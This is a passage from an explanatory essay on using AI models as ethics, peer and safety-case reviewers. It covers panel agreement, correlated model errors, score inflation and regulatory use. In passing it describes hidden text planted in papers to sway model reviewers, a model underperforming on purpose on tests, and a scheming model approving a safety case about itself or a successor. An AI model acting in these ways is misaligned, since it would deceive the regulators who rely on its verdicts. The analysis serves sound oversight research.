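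Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, came closer to testing judgment. They wrote 60 medical ethics dilemmas and asked five models whether to go ahead with the action proposed in each. Each model answered every dilemma three times, with the prompt unchanged and the model's randomness setting at the minimum.

| Model | Same answer all three times | Share of answers that were "yes" |
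|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 42% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 44% |

Llama, a small and fairly old model, never changed an answer, but it was the only dissenter in 13 of the 19 dilemmas where exactly one of the five models disagreed with the rest. Stability alone doesn't show good judgment, because a model that always said no would also never change an answer.

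### Asking different models

Any two of the five models gave the same answer 79% of the time, and their kappa was 0.55. That is higher than the 0.286 that Angell and colleagues found for British ethics committees, but the tasks were very different. A typical dilemma was 18 words long and had a single yes-or-no question, while the committees read whole applications.

The models agreed least on research ethics, where two of them differed 40% of the time, close to the 41% for the committees that gave final opinions on the WHEAT trial. But only nine dilemmas were about research ethics, and the confidence interval for kappa ran from −0.11 to 0.41.

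Like ethics boards, the models sometimes reached the same verdict for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' explanations for seven dilemmas where every model said no. The main justifications differed materially in two of them. The researchers didn't define correct answers, so their results can't show which model had the best judgment.

Zhao and colleagues modelled their test on the NeurIPS experiments, in which human committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. Each committee in their test was a single model. Each paper was first reviewed against about 60 criteria, and the model then compared papers two at a time, making up to 20,000 comparisons. A chess-style rating system turned the results into a ranking, and the top quarter of papers counted as accepted.

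Many pairs of these AI committees disagreed less often than the human committees did. Models from the same company agreed most. Some pairs from different companies disagreed more often than two committees that each accept a quarter of papers at random, which would disagree on 37.5% of papers.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair. All the model committees used the same criteria and accepted the same share of papers, and each paper went through about 15 comparisons. The human committees usually had three or four reviewers per paper, who applied their own standards. People might agree more if they followed the models' procedure. Zhao and colleagues also chose the criteria to predict citations, not quality.

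### Agreement without independence

Agreement among three reviewers is persuasive if each could have caught the others' mistakes. AI models may have learned the same mistakes, because companies train them on much of the same public text and use similar methods to turn them into assistants. For example, if most writing about AI tests treats a low score as proof that a model lacks an ability, models trained on that writing might all overlook the possibility that a model underperformed on purpose. Everyone who approved the Nimrod's safety case similarly shared one false assumption.

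Researchers can measure this overlap by checking how often models are wrong about the same items. If the errors of each pair of models have an average correlation of *r*, a panel of *n* models is worth roughly this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two AI responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of models and instructions for labelling online shopping data.

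| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

If models' errors are as correlated as Kohli reports, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so people also share errors, but less than the models do.

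Some shared errors may also occur because the items are hard for everyone, but Kohli found that difficulty accounted for at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voting would have achieved. Shared training may plausibly explain much of the rest, though neither Kohli nor Hossain and colleagues isolated the cause.

Using models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Better models don't necessarily help either. The three that Hossain and colleagues tested were 91–93% accurate, far better than the older, smaller models in the same experiment, but their errors overlapped more. On a second set of comparisons from a dataset for training safer models,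 the three models averaged 71% accuracy, and their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

A panel of models can still do better than its best member, as the panel of 21 did. Kohli's panel barely matched its best member on one dataset and did worse on the others. The effective number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, but it doesn't predict how accurate the panel's majority vote will be.

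### Are models as strict as experts?

Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers from two machine-learning conferences. They told it to be critical and gave it sample papers to show what each score meant. Its ratings still averaged 6.9 out of 10, compared with 5.7 from the human reviewers, and it inflated the ratings of weak papers most. At one conference, nearly all accepted papers had human ratings of at least 5. The same cutoff applied to the model's ratings would have admitted 479 of 500 rejected papers.

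Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by accepting the top quarter of papers, however high the scores were. A safety panel can't do that because it has to decide whether a system is safe enough, and a system can be safer than three-quarters of the others and still not be safe enough. Inflated scores are therefore a serious problem for a safety panel.

The scores also depended heavily on the instructions. GPT-5-mini gave an 8 to half the submissions when it had the sample papers and to 66% when it didn't. When told to act as the harshest reviewer on the committee, it gave an 8 to only 7%. None of these settings is obviously right, so whoever writes the instructions has a lot of influence over the verdict.

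An applicant can also try to influence the verdict. Zhu and colleagues hid text in papers to sway the model. General appeals for a good review raised the ratings only modestly, but text aimed at specific parts of the review could change the ratings and the weaknesses listed. A developer's safety case may run to hundreds of pages, so a human reviewer could easily miss such text. At a minimum, the panel should control how documents reach the model and check that the model receives only what a human reader would see.

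### Models review safety cases

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, tested four models on assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases. The three safety cases and one security case covered a self-driving car's lane-keeping system, a pump that delivers painkillers and a messaging server. The cases were in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format in which claims branch down to the arguments and evidence that support them. The researchers converted the diagrams to text before giving them to the models.

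Each model judged whether the argument was understandable, followed the notation's rules, was complete enough and could withstand criticism. With three styles of instruction and five runs of each task, this produced 960 reviews.

The models' average scores for the cases looked similar, between 2.5 and 3.75 on a scale from 1 (fully correct) to 5 (full of errors). But kappa between the models was close to zero, ranging from −0.16 to 0.15. These values may slightly exaggerate the disagreement, because this version of kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as a complete mismatch, and four cases offer little real variation to detect. Still, a developer could not have predicted one model's score from another's.

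One of the researchers then rated the reviews themselves, again with 1 as the best score and 5 as the worst. These are the averages when the instructions included step-by-step guidance and a sample review:

| Model | Informative | Free of invented content | Useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| GPT-4o | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.6 |

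The reviews were much more detailed than useful, so a panel that judges a review by how thorough it sounds could trust it too much.

The safety case for the painkiller pump claimed that the developer had dealt with the danger of overdosing, but offered no evidence. DeepSeek-R1 spotted this and suggested what evidence to add. Gemini also spotted it, but wrongly reported that a second claim, about underdosing, was unsupported too, apparently because the two claims had the same label in the diagram.

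All four models sometimes missed unsupported claims, and none reliably found every duplicated label. They also flagged outside documents that the case cited but the models had not received. Human experts would probably have known that those documents existed.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Current models are much more capable, so they probably make fewer such slips. Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in each case, so they could not calculate what share the models found. Anyone who repeats the test with newer models will need such a list.

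### A model that judges its own developer

None of these experiments asked a model to judge its own safety or the company that built it. One of Anthropic's own models reviewed the company's August risk report, and the review made the company's internal dispute public. This shows that such a model can produce unwelcome information, but a favourable verdict from one would be much less informative.

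One reason is that the developer controls the model's training and instructions and can run the review as often as it likes. Without meaning to cheat, the developer could get a lenient verdict by settling on the wording that produced the reviews it found most reasonable. If the same model helped write the safety case or run the tests behind it, the model may also overlook a gap in review that it missed the first time.

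The problem is worse when the safety case is about scheming. A model's assurance that it isn't scheming is useful only if the model is honest, which is what the safety case is supposed to establish. A scheming model would have a strong reason to approve the case. It might also approve a case about a copy of itself or a successor with similar goals. A specific objection from the model is more useful than its approval, because people can check the objection without trusting the model.

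A model from another company would avoid the most direct conflict of interest, but might still share the first model's mistakes. If a regulator uses any model as a reviewer, it should choose the model and write the instructions itself, before it sees the case. It should also publish the result of every run.

### What could a panel use models for?

The evidence for using AI models as reviewers is strongest for completeness checks. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review*, three AI assistants answered 32 standard questions about each of six clinical trial applications. Two reviewers who did not know which assistant had written each answer rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 57% of ChatGPT's and 45% of CoPilot's. Claude took about seven minutes and found the most departures from official guidance. For an AI safety case, a model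 could check whether the developer has defined "severe harm" and whether every claim has evidence attached.

Models can also suggest defeaters. In the self-driving case, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the developer had used the same test logs to support a claim about the system's design and another about its operation, and that the logs might not cover both. A person with access to the logs could check that fairly quickly. As with a checklist, human reviewers should write their own lists of doubts before seeing the model's. False alarms will take up some of their time, but missing a hazard is much worse.

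In *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, the journalist Celina Zhao (2025) describes the hope that models will catch errors and omissions so that board members can concentrate on harder ethical questions. Critics fear that members will rely too much on the models. A panel could reduce that risk by treating a model's objections as leads to investigate and giving no weight to its approval.

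Disagreement between models can help a regulator decide which cases need a second panel. Kohli's nine models were unanimous on 319 items and divided on 681. Their majority answer was wrong on about 29 of the unanimous items and 251 of the divided ones. Sending every divided item to people would have caught about 90% of the errors, compared with 68% for the same number of items chosen at random. Nobody has shown that this works for safety cases, which are far longer and more complex.

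The 29 unanimous errors are a reason to keep human review even when the models agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing models on a small set of examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes they share. A regulator could do this with the practice cases it uses to test human panels, and see which planted hazards all the models miss. This would show where agreement between models is least reliable, but only for the kinds of hazard the regulator thought to plant.
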